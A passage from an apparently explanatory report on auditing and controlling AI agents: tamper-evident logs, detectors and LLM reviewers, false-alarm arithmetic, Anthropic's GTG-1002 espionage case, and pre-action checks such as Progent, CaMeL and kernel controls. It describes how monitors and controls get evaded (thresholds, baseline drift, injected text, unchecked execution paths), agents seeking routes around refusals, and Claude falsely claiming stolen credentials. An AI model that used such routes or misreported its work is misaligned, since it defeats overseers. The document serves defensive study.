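The logging program computes h(1) from h(0) and record 1, then h(2) from h(1) and record 2, and so on to h(4). It stores each hash beside its record.

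Suppose an accomplice in the company changes the account number in record 3 to the supplier's real one. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets the stored values for h(1) and h(2), but a different value for h(3). If the accomplice deletes record 3 instead, the mismatch appears at record 4, because the program computed h(4) from h(3) and the auditor has to compute it from h(2). Inserting a record or swapping two also causes a mismatch.

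But the hash function isn't secret. The accomplice can alter record 3, calculate a new h(3), use that to calculate a new h(4), and store both. The chain is then consistent again, so the auditor can detect the change only by comparing the new h(4) with a copy of the original, held somewhere the accomplice can't reach. The auditor can use the same copy to detect that record 4 has been deleted, which the log alone wouldn't show because the first three records still form a valid chain.

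If the company sends the latest hash to an outside party every hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of records without being detected. The copies also help locate tampering, by narrowing it to the records between the last hash that matches and the first that doesn't. The company still needs a backup to restore the original text.

Kühlewind and Birkholz would use a transparency log, an outside service that registers signed records and returns a receipt for each. Anyone with the receipt can later prove that the record existed in that form. The service is also meant to show every auditor the same history, whereas a company with a private chain could keep two versions and show them to different auditors. In case the service itself is compromised, they suggest registering records with several services and checking that they agree.

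None of these methods can reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the logging program never writes down the payment order, the bank's acceptance becomes record 3, and the program computes a valid h(3) from it. A hash chain also preserves a false record just as well as a true one. An attacker who knows about the chain would do better to act where no program is recording than to alter old records. The company would then need another party's log, such as the bank's, to notice the gap.

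### A gap in Copilot's audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot had a gap in its audit log in 2025. Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot could summarise a file for a user without the expected entry showing that it had accessed the file. A later search of the log for everyone who had seen that file through Copilot would have missed this user.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft on 4 July 2025 and published an account of it in August. According to him, Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below its highest rating, and scheduled a fix for 17 August. It decided not to assign a CVE, the public reference number that security teams use to track flaws, and told him it had no plans to notify customers. It reasoned that the fix would reach customers automatically and the flaw was not critical. Korman also pointed out that Michael Bargury,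 of the security company Zenity, had described the problem publicly a year earlier.

Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for a flaw that lets an intruder in, since the fix protects customers from that flaw from then on. It works less well for a flaw in an audit log, because repairing the service doesn't restore the entries missing from earlier months. A company that relied on the log in an investigation or a lawsuit would need to know that it might be incomplete. Korman made much the same objection.

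The case doesn't establish how often anyone exploited the gap, and the missing log entries would make that hard to determine. It does show the disadvantage of relying on one record. Microsoft ran the assistant, stored the files and kept the log, so most customers had no independent record to compare it with. A hash chain would not have helped, because nobody had altered an entry.

### What the law requires

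The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. A system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act specifies which fields to log only for certain biometric identification systems, and its logging article doesn't require a hash chain or anything equivalent.

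These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the postponement may matter little to Alice's company. Rules on payments and accounts already apply to it. Kühlewind and Birkholz cite the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the EU's second Payment Services Directive as requiring companies to be able to attribute transactions, show who authorised them and audit them. An ordinary log may record only that a payment went through, which doesn't establish who wanted it.

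Even a complete record may not settle who is liable for an agent's mistake. Otsuka and colleagues note that the AI Act classifies risks but does not assign responsibility when a delegated agent acts outside its mandate. Biometric Update reports from the Authenticate 2026 conference that the existing body of law on delegation was written with human representatives, such as estate agents, in mind. When a human representative is involved, a court or regulator can compare evidence about the transaction with the relevant laws and policies. The industry has not yet settled what evidence to require for AI agents, or when to require it.

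### The IETF's session on traceability

In May 2026 Kühlewind asked the IETF to hold a session on forming a working group called AUDIT, short for Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. The group would define common audit records and a way for services to pass each other the identifiers that link those records. In the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), Thomas Fossati saw "quite a lot of overlap" with the work of existing groups, including the ones responsible for OAuth and workload identity.

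The IETF declined the request on 6 July, shortly before its summer meeting in Vienna. The subject returned at the November meeting in San Francisco as a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to judge whether a problem is clear enough and interests enough people to justify a working group. According to the agenda, the organisers allowed no presentations of draft solutions. Kühlewind was to explain the difference between logging and auditing. Three other speakers had five minutes each, on consumers, on companies that set up cloud services, and on auditing audio and text. The longest item was a half-hour open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter.

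The overlap that Fossati noticed is a reason both for and against creating a separate group. The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz mostly combines existing standards, so each existing group could add its own part. But the OAuth group handles the delegation chain, the workload group handles the agent's identifier and a third group handles the receipts, and an investigator needs all three to fit together. A separate group would have the clearest responsibility for making them fit, but it would be starting late, because some companies already have agents in production and are choosing their own log formats.

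Flanagan, writing after the meeting, accepts that records of who was involved and with what authority would help assign liability. But her concern about services linking one person's activities also applies to traceability records.

### The cost of keeping everything

If a company keeps only short records of what a language model agent did, it often can't find out what went wrong by running the agent again. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 workshop where more than 400 participants discussed AI incidents. Participants noted that a model may give different outputs under similar conditions, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce what happened. Ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and accounts may also miss a prompt injection. Participants wanted additional records of the model's reasoning and execution, and better ways to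 preserve evidence.

Such records can grow quickly because an agent's program sends the model everything the agent has read so far each time it calls the model. Suppose the invoice agent calls the model 150 times in a task, and each call adds 4 kilobytes of text, for a total of 600 kilobytes. If the program logs the full input on every call, it stores 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 150) kilobytes, or about 45 megabytes, roughly 75 times as much. A company with a thousand such tasks a day would accumulate about 8 terabytes in six months. Storing each piece of text once and referring back to it would reduce that to about 110 gigabytes without losing evidence.

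Privacy is harder to fix. A full log of Alice's agent contains her instructions, her suppliers' bank details and anything else that was in the mailbox. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that the identifiers linking the records may show a service that receives them which other agents took part earlier, roughly how large the task is and how its steps fit together. They suggest encrypting those identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them, or giving each service a different one. Either measure makes it harder, partly by design, for the services to compare records with one another.

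A full log is also worth stealing. Replacing tokens with hashes keeps the tokens out of the log, but it doesn't remove secrets in ordinary text, such as a password in an e-mail the agent read.

Tamper evidence also complicates deletion. If the company later has to delete a supplier's personal details from record 1, the hash chain will show a mismatch there, just as it would for a fraudster's edit. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future specifications to allow the registered record to contain only a hash of the conversation, with the text held elsewhere. The company could then delete the text and leave the chain intact, but it could no longer show what was in the conversation.

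A hash also hides short pieces of data badly. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a thief with an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and look for a match. To prevent this, the company can add a long random value to the data before hashing it, and keep that value out of the log.

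## Finding misuse in the records

If Alice's company runs a thousand tasks a day and each makes 150 model calls, its logs grow by at least 150,000 entries daily. Nobody can read them all, so companies use detectors, which flag suspicious activity for a person or another program to handle. Some detectors apply fixed rules, some compare an agent's behavior with its past behavior, and some are language models that review what an agent has done.

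### Fixed rules

A fixed rule needs only fields from the log and a condition written in advance. For example, Alice's company might want an alert whenever the invoice agent pays an account that isn't on file. The rule outputs yes or no, and anyone can check why.

Purview, Microsoft's software for protecting company data, works partly this way. Microsoft's customer notice *Insider risk management for risky agents* describes a policy that turns on automatically for agents hosted on two Microsoft platforms, Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry. The policy raises an alert when an agent's activity exceeds set thresholds. Microsoft expected to finish introducing it by late April 2026.

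An attacker who learns or guesses a threshold can stay below it. Rules that match known malicious text or software recognise only what defenders have already seen. Attackers used to lose time when a new rule forced them to rebuild their tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its tools and rebuilt those that were detected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

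Rules about results should hold up better than rules about wording. A fraudster can reword his invoice, but the rule about accounts on file will still catch him unless he first gets his own account added.

### Departures from usual behaviour

Companies often can't predict what misuse will look like, so they can have a program build a baseline, a statistical description of what each agent normally does, and compare new activity with it. The program usually outputs a score or risk level.

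Microsoft documents a system of this kind for Entra, its identity service. Six things can lead it to mark an agent as risky:

- The agent accesses resources that it doesn't usually access.
- It signs in more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to reach something it has no permission for.
- It signs in on behalf of a user whose own account already looks risky.
- Its activity matches attack patterns that Microsoft knows about.
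- An administrator confirms that someone has compromised it.

Only the first two detections clearly compare the agent with its own past behavior, and the last records a decision a person has already made. Microsoft labels all six "offline", meaning it makes them after a sign-in rather than during it, so the invoice agent may already have paid before Microsoft flags it.

This system might well notice a thief who tries a stolen token at one service after another, but it would probably miss the forged invoice. The hijacked agent signs in as often as usual, opens the usual mailbox and pays through the usual bank. Only the account number is new, and none of the six signs covers that. An abusive customer who commits fraud from the first day is also hard to catch, because fraud becomes his agent's baseline.

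An attacker who knows about a baseline can imitate it, or change an agent's behaviour so slowly that the baseline shifts too. Legitimate changes may also set off false alerts, such as when the invoice agent signs in three times as often at the end of a quarter or starts using a new accounting system. Agents' behaviour varies more than that of ordinary programs because they choose their own route through each task, and an alert threshold loose enough to allow for this also lets an attacker do more without being detected.

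### Language models that review activity

A language model can read the invoice itself as well as the log entries about it, so it can judge things that are hard to put in a rule, such as whether a sentence in an e-mail is meant to give the agent orders.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, describe a reviewer that looks for prompt injection. It first finds the text that most influenced the agent's action. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and attention weights measure how much one token influences another in the model's calculations. For each token i that the agent has read, AgentWatcher averages the weights that connect it to the tokens of the action. If A(i) is that average, the score for a run of w tokens is

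S(i) = (A(i) + A(i+1) + … + A(i+w−1)) / w

AgentWatcher keeps several of the highest-scoring runs, with some of the text around them. A second language model then receives these extracts, the user's instruction, the agent's action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. It gives a short explanation and answers "yes" or "no". If the answer is "yes", it also quotes the suspicious text.

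The extracts matter because many detectors do badly on long texts, and the invoice agent may have read 600 kilobytes by the end of a task. In a test on long government reports, one type of attack succeeded 86% of the time with no defence, 85% with an existing detector called PromptArmor, and 6% with AgentWatcher.

AgentWatcher also did well on shorter tasks. On AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents that use tools, attacks succeeded 22% of the time without a defence and at most 1% with AgentWatcher. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. These scores are for AgentDojo's standard attacks, and an attack designed to get past AgentWatcher might succeed more often.

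A language model that reviews an agent has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. The rules can also leave gaps. Wang and colleagues suggest treating text as harmless when it comes from the source the user named. If Alice tells the agent to act on a supplier's e-mail, this rule would exempt a forged invoice sent from that supplier's hacked mailbox.

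Some reviewers may also read the reasoning that an agent's model writes before it acts. OpenAI found in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

### What the makers document and what they claim

Microsoft has been adding AI reviewers to its security products. Its *Announcing public preview* (Freitas, January 2026) describes an agent that searches customers' security data for hidden threats and writes alerts with explanations and suggested remedies. On 19 October, the company announced Guardian Agents, which watch other AI agents.

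Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes how two new features work together. Dynamic Agent Risk combines signals from identity systems, devices, networks, data and the agent's own activity, and updates its risk assessment as the agent works. Dynamic Conditional Access restricts the agent as the risk rises. For example, if an agent that processes expenses reads suspicious instructions and then attempts an unrelated action, the system could take away its permission to approve expenses but let it continue to review them. If the risk rose further, the system could isolate or stop the agent.

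This describes what the features are supposed to do, with little detail on how they reach a score. Purview's scoring is also described in little detail. On a community page by Emily Perina (2026), a Microsoft employee explained that Purview compares an agent's activity with set indicators and baselines, then combines the results into a risk score. Another participant asked whether any documentation covered this in detail.

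Some claims go further than the documentation supports. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* reports that Guardian Agents can watch and moderate every action of every agent at all hours. Microsoft writes in its setup guidance for Entra that blocking risky agents leaves legitimate ones "unaffected". But Entra also lets administrators mark false positives, so Microsoft evidently expects the system to flag some legitimate agents.

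Guardian Agents are AI agents themselves, so they can make mistakes too. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'* quotes Nadim Abdo, a Microsoft vice-president, as writing that "we should not ask a model to be its own security authority". Microsoft's approach is to surround its agents with controls that no model can change. A misled guardian would do the least harm if those controls let it reduce another agent's access but never increase it.

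SecureAuth, an identity company, makes similarly broad claims. According to Biometric Update's *SecureAuth launches platform to govern AI agent identities in real time*, the company's product builds a baseline for every agent and looks for drift and anomalies. SecureAuth's chief executive says the platform decides whether each transaction should go ahead "for every action, for every agent, every time". The article draws on the company's release and doesn't explain how the detection works.

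Microsoft's Entra documentation and these accounts of the October launch and SecureAuth's platform give no detection or false-alarm rates and cite no independent tests. Wang and colleagues measured some other detectors, but they were comparing them with their own detector, so they aren't entirely neutral. Meta's PromptGuard reduced the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed from 73% to 40% and still let 13% of attacks succeed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard let 5% to 7% succeed and did not reduce the share of harmless tasks completed.

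### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, 10 of which are malicious. Its detector flags 90% of malicious actions and 0.1% of legitimate ones. It catches 9 of the 10 malicious actions but also flags about 1,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred identifies real misuse.

In general, if N is the number of actions, m the number of malicious ones, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

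share of alerts that are true = dm / (dm + f(N − m))

If each alert takes five minutes to check, the 1,009 alerts need 84 hours of work a day. It would take more than ten full-time employees to find nine real attacks. The table shows how these numbers change with either rate.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share true | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
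| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 7 |
| 90% | 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 50% | 1 |
| 30% | 0.0009% | 3 | 9 | 25% | 7 |

In the second row, an attacker adapts and cuts detection to 30%. The company now misses seven attacks a day instead of one, but alerts have fallen only from 1,009 to 1,003. The staff are as busy as before and would probably not notice the change.

For half the alerts to be true at 90% detection, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.0009%, or one false alarm per 111,000 honest actions. That is roughly 111 times lower than the original detector's rate. Even then, an attacker who cut detection to 30% would reduce the share of true alerts to a quarter.

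Published tests are usually far too small to demonstrate such a low rate, which would take hundreds of thousands of harmless cases. AgentWatcher's loss of two percentage points on harmless tasks would mean 200 more failed tasks a day at a company that ran 10,000.

Judging whole tasks instead of single actions can greatly reduce false alerts. If each task contains 100 actions, the million actions make up 10,000 tasks. Suppose the ten malicious actions are in ten different tasks, and the detector still catches 90% of malicious tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. It would produce 9 true alerts and about 10 false ones. This requires the detector to be that accurate on whole tasks. If it instead checks each action separately and flags a task whenever any action looks bad, it would wrongly flag about 9.5% of honest tasks, or about 950, assuming the errors are independent.

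A company could also give the first detector's alerts to a language model. If the model kept 90% of the true alerts and dismissed 99% of the false ones, about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones would remain. This estimate is optimistic, because the detector and the model may make the same mistakes. For example, both might flag an honest supplier for an unusual invoice.

All this assumes that the company knows its detection rate, which it can't learn from alerts alone because missed attacks don't produce any. It can plant test attacks and count how many the detector finds, but the result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

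False alarms also matter more when an alert automatically blocks an agent. According to Microsoft's guidance, a company without an access policy gets detection but no enforcement. With a strict policy and the rates in the first row, the company would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate actions a day. Gradual restrictions, like those in the expenses example, would at least make each false alarm less disruptive.

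### What an AI laboratory can see

The AI laboratory that runs the model can compare accounts, so it may notice a fraudster who splits his work among several. A company like Alice's can see only its own account, but it knows things about its agent that the laboratory doesn't.

| Observer | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The AI laboratory | Requests to its models from many customers, and similar patterns under different names | Whether a payment was legitimate, what happened at the bank, or what an attacker did with another laboratory's model |
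| Alice's company | Her instructions and role, the supplier's history, the bank's records and any complaints | Whether the same attacker is using other accounts or has attacked other companies |

A stolen AI key shows why both views are useful. Anthropic's 2026 report describes criminals, probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who stole keys for AI services during several break-ins and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. At first, the requests would probably look to a laboratory as if they came from a legitimate customer, and it would need to notice that they had become malicious. The customer could notice sooner, if somebody was checking, that its own staff hadn't made the requests.

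Cloud providers also have a broad view. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* reports Microsoft's figures for 90 days of activity on AI systems in its Azure cloud. Malicious links passed through model and tool outputs made up 52% of the attack activity that Microsoft detected, and abuse of identities and credentials made up 10%. If identity and credential abuse is harder to detect than malicious links, its true share is higher.

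### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

The best-known case from a laboratory's records is a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

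The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The system made several requests a second at its busiest.

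Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators had deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. A detector that judged one request at a time would have had much less evidence of misuse. Anthropic doesn't give a start date, so outsiders can't tell how long the group operated before anyone noticed.

Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. Such mistakes can also mislead investigators, because a log in which a model claims to have stolen a password doesn't prove that it did.

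Security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, which other organisations can search for in their own logs. His complaint seems fair, since a company that Anthropic hadn't notified could do little with the report to check whether it had been a target. Ars Technica quoted researchers who doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic cites the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which are good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show how it arrived at its figure of 80% to 90%.

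After the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### What later reports add

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked at 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared the accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100.

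GTG-1002 had a risk score of 100, but a fixed rule that counted techniques would have ranked it with much less dangerous accounts. It used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (r = 0.27). GTG-1002 differed in the software it had built around the model, which let the AI carry out one stage of an attack after another.

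Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and is developing signals for long sequences of autonomous actions. It also blocks some prohibited requests to its most capable models as they arrive.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many Anthropic missed or whether those behaved differently.

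Anthropic's next major threat report came out on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and that free software now reproduces much of it. The report also provides indicators of compromise, which the earlier one lacked.

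Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and warns that they aren't typical. According to Microsoft's annual threat report, as quoted by Mondaq, people still direct most of the campaigns Microsoft observed.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, during this period. It points out that these models have extra safeguards, which may well be the reason. But the records would look the same if someone had misused the models without being detected.

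## Checking each action before it runs

A detector that reads the logs may find the forged invoice only after the bank has paid it. To prevent the payment, the company needs an action check, a decision made outside the agent's language model to allow or refuse one action before it runs. Surapani and colleagues trace this idea to complete mediation, an old security principle that a system should check every attempted access when it happens. An access token instead grants permission in advance.

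The check runs outside the model so that text in an invoice can't change the check's rules. Surapani and colleagues want it to consider the authority for an action and the source of the content behind it, the same two things they would trace in a log. OAuth tokens supply much of the evidence about authority, but evidence about the content's source is harder to get.

### One payment at the gateway

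The gateway between the company's agents and outside services is a common place for the check. Suppose the fraudster's invoice has hijacked the invoice agent, which now orders a payment of £1,840 to account 20461973. The gateway handles the order like this:

1. It checks the agent's certificate and confirms that the sender holds the matching private key. The order really does come from accounts/invoice-agent.
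2. It checks the token. Alice delegated authority to this agent, the scope includes payments.create, and the token hasn't expired.
3. It compares the order with the company's rules. One rule allows payments only to accounts on an approved list, and 20461973 isn't on it.
4. It refuses the order and returns the reason to the agent's program.
5. It records the order, the refusal, the rule responsible and the task number.

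The agent's identity and authority are genuine, so only the payee rule stops the fraud. If the order had passed, the gateway would have attached the bank credential and forwarded the order. The agent should have no copy of that credential, or it could pay without going through the gateway.

Giving a reason for the refusal lets the agent move on to the next invoice, but it also gives an overreaching agent a hint about what to try next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path when someone denies them permission.

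### Three rules and what they stop

Alice's company might start with these rules:

- **Approved payees:** allow a payment only to an account on the payee list.
- **Amount limits:** refuse a payment above £5,000, or one that would take the day's total above £20,000.
- **No new payee from an e-mail:** refuse to pay an account, or add it to the payee list, if its number came from an e-mail.

| Bad payment | Approved payees | Amount limits | No new payee from an e-mail |
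|---|---|---|---|
| A forged invoice requests £1,840 for the fraudster's account | Stops it | Allows it | Stops it |
| The hijacked agent adds that account to the payee list, then pays it | Allows it | Allows it | Stops it |
| A forged invoice leads the agent to pay £60,000 to a real supplier's own account | Allows it | Stops it | Allows it |
| The agent pays a genuine £1,840 invoice twice | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
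| A supplier on the list bills £1,840 for goods it never delivered | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

The gateway has to keep a record of earlier orders to catch the double payment. Zhou and Zhang describe a related problem with shared limits. An agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two others, each with a limit of one, and together they buy two. The solution is to check the shared limit and reserve part of it in one indivisible step before each purchase.

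Zhou and Zhang also recommend giving every retry the same identifier as the original order, so the receiving service can detect a repeat. Ordinary software retries predictably, but after a timeout an agent may split the order or switch to another tool, and the new request may not carry the old identifier. Recording which invoice numbers the company has already paid would catch many of these repeats.

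The rules also block some legitimate payments. If a supplier changes banks, its next invoice will go unpaid until someone confirms the new account and updates the list. That delay is probably worth it, because a fraudster would also claim that the supplier's bank details had changed.

A gateway can apply the payee list and the amount limits using only the order and its own records, but it can't apply the e-mail rule that way because an account number doesn't show where it came from.

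### Progent writes rules for each task

A fixed policy has to suit every task the agent might receive. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progent* that a policy loose enough for all tasks blocks too few attacks, while one written for a single task gets in the way of the others. Their system uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. Before the agent reads anything from outside, this model receives Alice's instruction and the list of tools, then lists which tools the agent may call and with what arguments.

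Ordinary code compares every call with the policy and blocks any call that matches no rule. The company can also set fixed rules that the generated policy can't override, such as a ban on certain payments.

An agent often discovers partway through a task what it needs to do next, so Progent can revise the policy after each tool result. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A revised policy P′ is a narrowing if

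A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing that P didn't already allow. Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. A solver, which is software that settles logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. A forged invoice may fool the model into proposing an expansion, but the solver will still identify it as one.

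The invoice agent's protection depends heavily on the starting policy, because Alice's instruction contains no account numbers. If the policy starts by allowing no payments, adding each supplier's account expands it and needs approval. If it starts by allowing payments to any account, the model could later narrow it to the account in a forged invoice, and Progent would apply that change automatically. Progent guarantees that permissions don't grow without approval, which doesn't cover a payment that was allowed from the start. A fixed ban on payments to accounts outside the payee list would block payment to the forged invoice's account.

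Progent also assumes that Alice's instruction is honest. It covers only tool calls, so it doesn't stop an attack that only changes what the agent writes to her. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. It also warns that a hostile tool result could lead Progent to relax its limits. The solver addresses this only if whoever reviews expansions of those limits rejects the bad ones.

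Shi and colleagues found that Progent left agents about as useful as before on two sets of tests, while greatly reducing the success of standard attacks. They approved every expansion automatically in those runs, so a reviewer who refused bad expansions could make agents safer than the tests suggest, but refusing or delaying good ones could make them less useful.

In one set of tests, 6% of policy updates were expansions. At that rate, if a company ran 1,000 tasks a day and each led to ten updates, people would receive 600 approval requests a day.

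### CaMeL tracks where data came from

Progent's rules can refer to an account number but not to its source. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps track of sources and so can enforce the e-mail rule. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains that it uses two language models. A planning model sees Alice's instruction but not the invoices, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice agent, the program might do this:

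1. Fetch the e-mails that contain new invoices.
2. Extract the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount from each.
3. Look up the supplier's account in the accounting system.
4. Pay the amount to that account.

A separate, quarantined model extracts the data from the invoice but can't call tools or send instructions to the planning model. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their tags against a policy, then allows or refuses the call. The company could use a policy to require that the account number in a payment come from the accounting system.

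The fraudster's text can't add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the invoice. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of injected text that changes a recipient's address. The tags are meant to catch that change. But the amount has to come from the invoice, so the fraudster can still choose it, and CaMeL therefore needs the amount limits too. Somebody also has to write CaMeL's policies and label its sources correctly.

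Planning in advance requires more detailed tool documentation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed an exact description of what each tool returns, because the planning model writes code to process results it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can work out the format when a result arrives. The paper describes writing this documentation as a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

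Tasks are harder when their steps appear only in material the agent has to read. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by e-mail. Progent can expand its policy once the agent has read the list, but a planning model without access to the list can't include those steps in its program.

This may explain why accounts of CaMeL's usefulness differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. Shi and colleagues, who have a rival design, write that CaMeL makes agents less useful and requires changes to their internal structure. Paying invoices is a predictable job, so it probably suits CaMeL well.

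*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL works with a rented model whose inner workings the company can't see. The paper also argues against using Python, because some of its features make it hard to prove, before a program runs, that information won't flow where it shouldn't.

| | Plain rules | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The company, in advance | A language model for each task, within the company's fixed rules | The company's data policies, plus a program that a model writes for each task |
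| What the check examines | The tool and its arguments | The tool and its arguments | The tool, its arguments and their sources |
| Main assumption | The rules are correct and up to date | Alice's instruction is honest, and the approver rejects bad expansions | Alice's instruction is honest, and the tags and policies are correct |
| Main cost in usefulness | Honest exceptions wait until someone changes a rule | Approval requests, or blocked steps if nobody approves them | Tools need exact documentation, and the agent can't easily follow steps it finds along the way |

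### Actions that never reach a check

All these checks work only on actions that pass through them. Shi and colleagues check tool calls because, they write, all of an agent's external effects occur through those calls. A November 2026 study by Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, in *guardscope*, gives reason to doubt this claim.

The researchers identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. The agent can call a tool over the web, but its code may also start another program, open a network connection directly, or use the machine's scheduler to run a job later. The researchers compared these paths with eight arrangements of controls, ranging from no control to gateways, checks inside the agent's program, and checks in the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which programs rely on to reach files and the network.

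To measure coverage, the researchers replayed the same 15 test actions under each arrangement. They used a real agent program, Pi, but no language model, so that every run was identical. The controls included the gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, Pi's own permission checks, and ActPlane, a kernel-level control. Before each run, the researchers confirmed that the control could refuse a forbidden action. They compared the control's records with those of a separate sensor that recorded kernel activity.

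An action counted as checked if it passed through a control, and as prevented if something other than the rules, such as a network block, stopped it. Otherwise it had bypassed the control. The main results were:

- With checks inside Pi and a gateway in front of the tools, 8 of the 15 actions (53%) took effect unchecked. These were the actions that started programs, wrote files, accessed credentials or connected directly to the network.
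- ActPlane also missed 8 of the 15, but almost the opposite ones. It missed all seven tool calls and one direct network message.
- A gateway that handled every tool call and blocked other network traffic checked seven actions and prevented two, which leaves six unchecked.

Together, ActPlane and the checks inside Pi would have missed only the one network message, although the researchers didn't run that combination. Adding a gateway to the checks inside Pi didn't help in the same way, because both covered the same tool calls. According to the study, five of the 15 paths bypass every arrangement that operates outside the kernel.

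Kernel-level checks can record that a program connected to the bank, but not the account number in the order or the tool that sent it. They also pick up activity from unrelated programs on the same machine. ActPlane worked on only one of the kernel versions the researchers tried.

The study also classified existing products, mostly from their documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only product at the kernel level. Toyoda and colleagues classify Progent and CaMeL as checks inside the agent's program, so both would have the same gaps.

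The researchers chose the test actions, so the 53% figure doesn't show how often a typical agent acts unchecked. The tests cover only four of the 15 paths, and the researchers derived the results for the others by analysis. They measured whether an action reached a control, not whether the control made the right decision.

For the invoice agent, the size of the gap depends on its tools. Many of the unchecked paths may not exist if it can use only the mailbox, the accounting system and the bank, but they probably do if it can run commands. Keeping the bank credential at the gateway would still help, because the agent couldn't make payments through an unchecked connection to the bank.

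### How a request reaches Alice's phone

Some payments above £5,000 are genuine, so the company may prefer to ask Alice about them instead of refusing them all. Kasselman and colleagues suggest an OpenID protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which contacts her outside the agent's own interface:

1. The agent's program asks the authorisation server for permission to pay £7,200 to a supplier.
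2. The server decides that this payment needs Alice's confirmation.
3. An authenticator app on her phone shows a notification asking her to approve or deny it.
4. If she approves, the server issues an authorisation that the agent can present. The agent never sees the credentials she uses to approve.

Many agents ask for confirmation in their own window, which is simpler. The IETF draft says that an agent must not treat that confirmation as sufficient authorisation, and should turn it into a grant from the server before acting. Without that grant, the bank has only the agent's report of what Alice clicked, and a hijacked agent could invent a click or show her one payment while ordering another.

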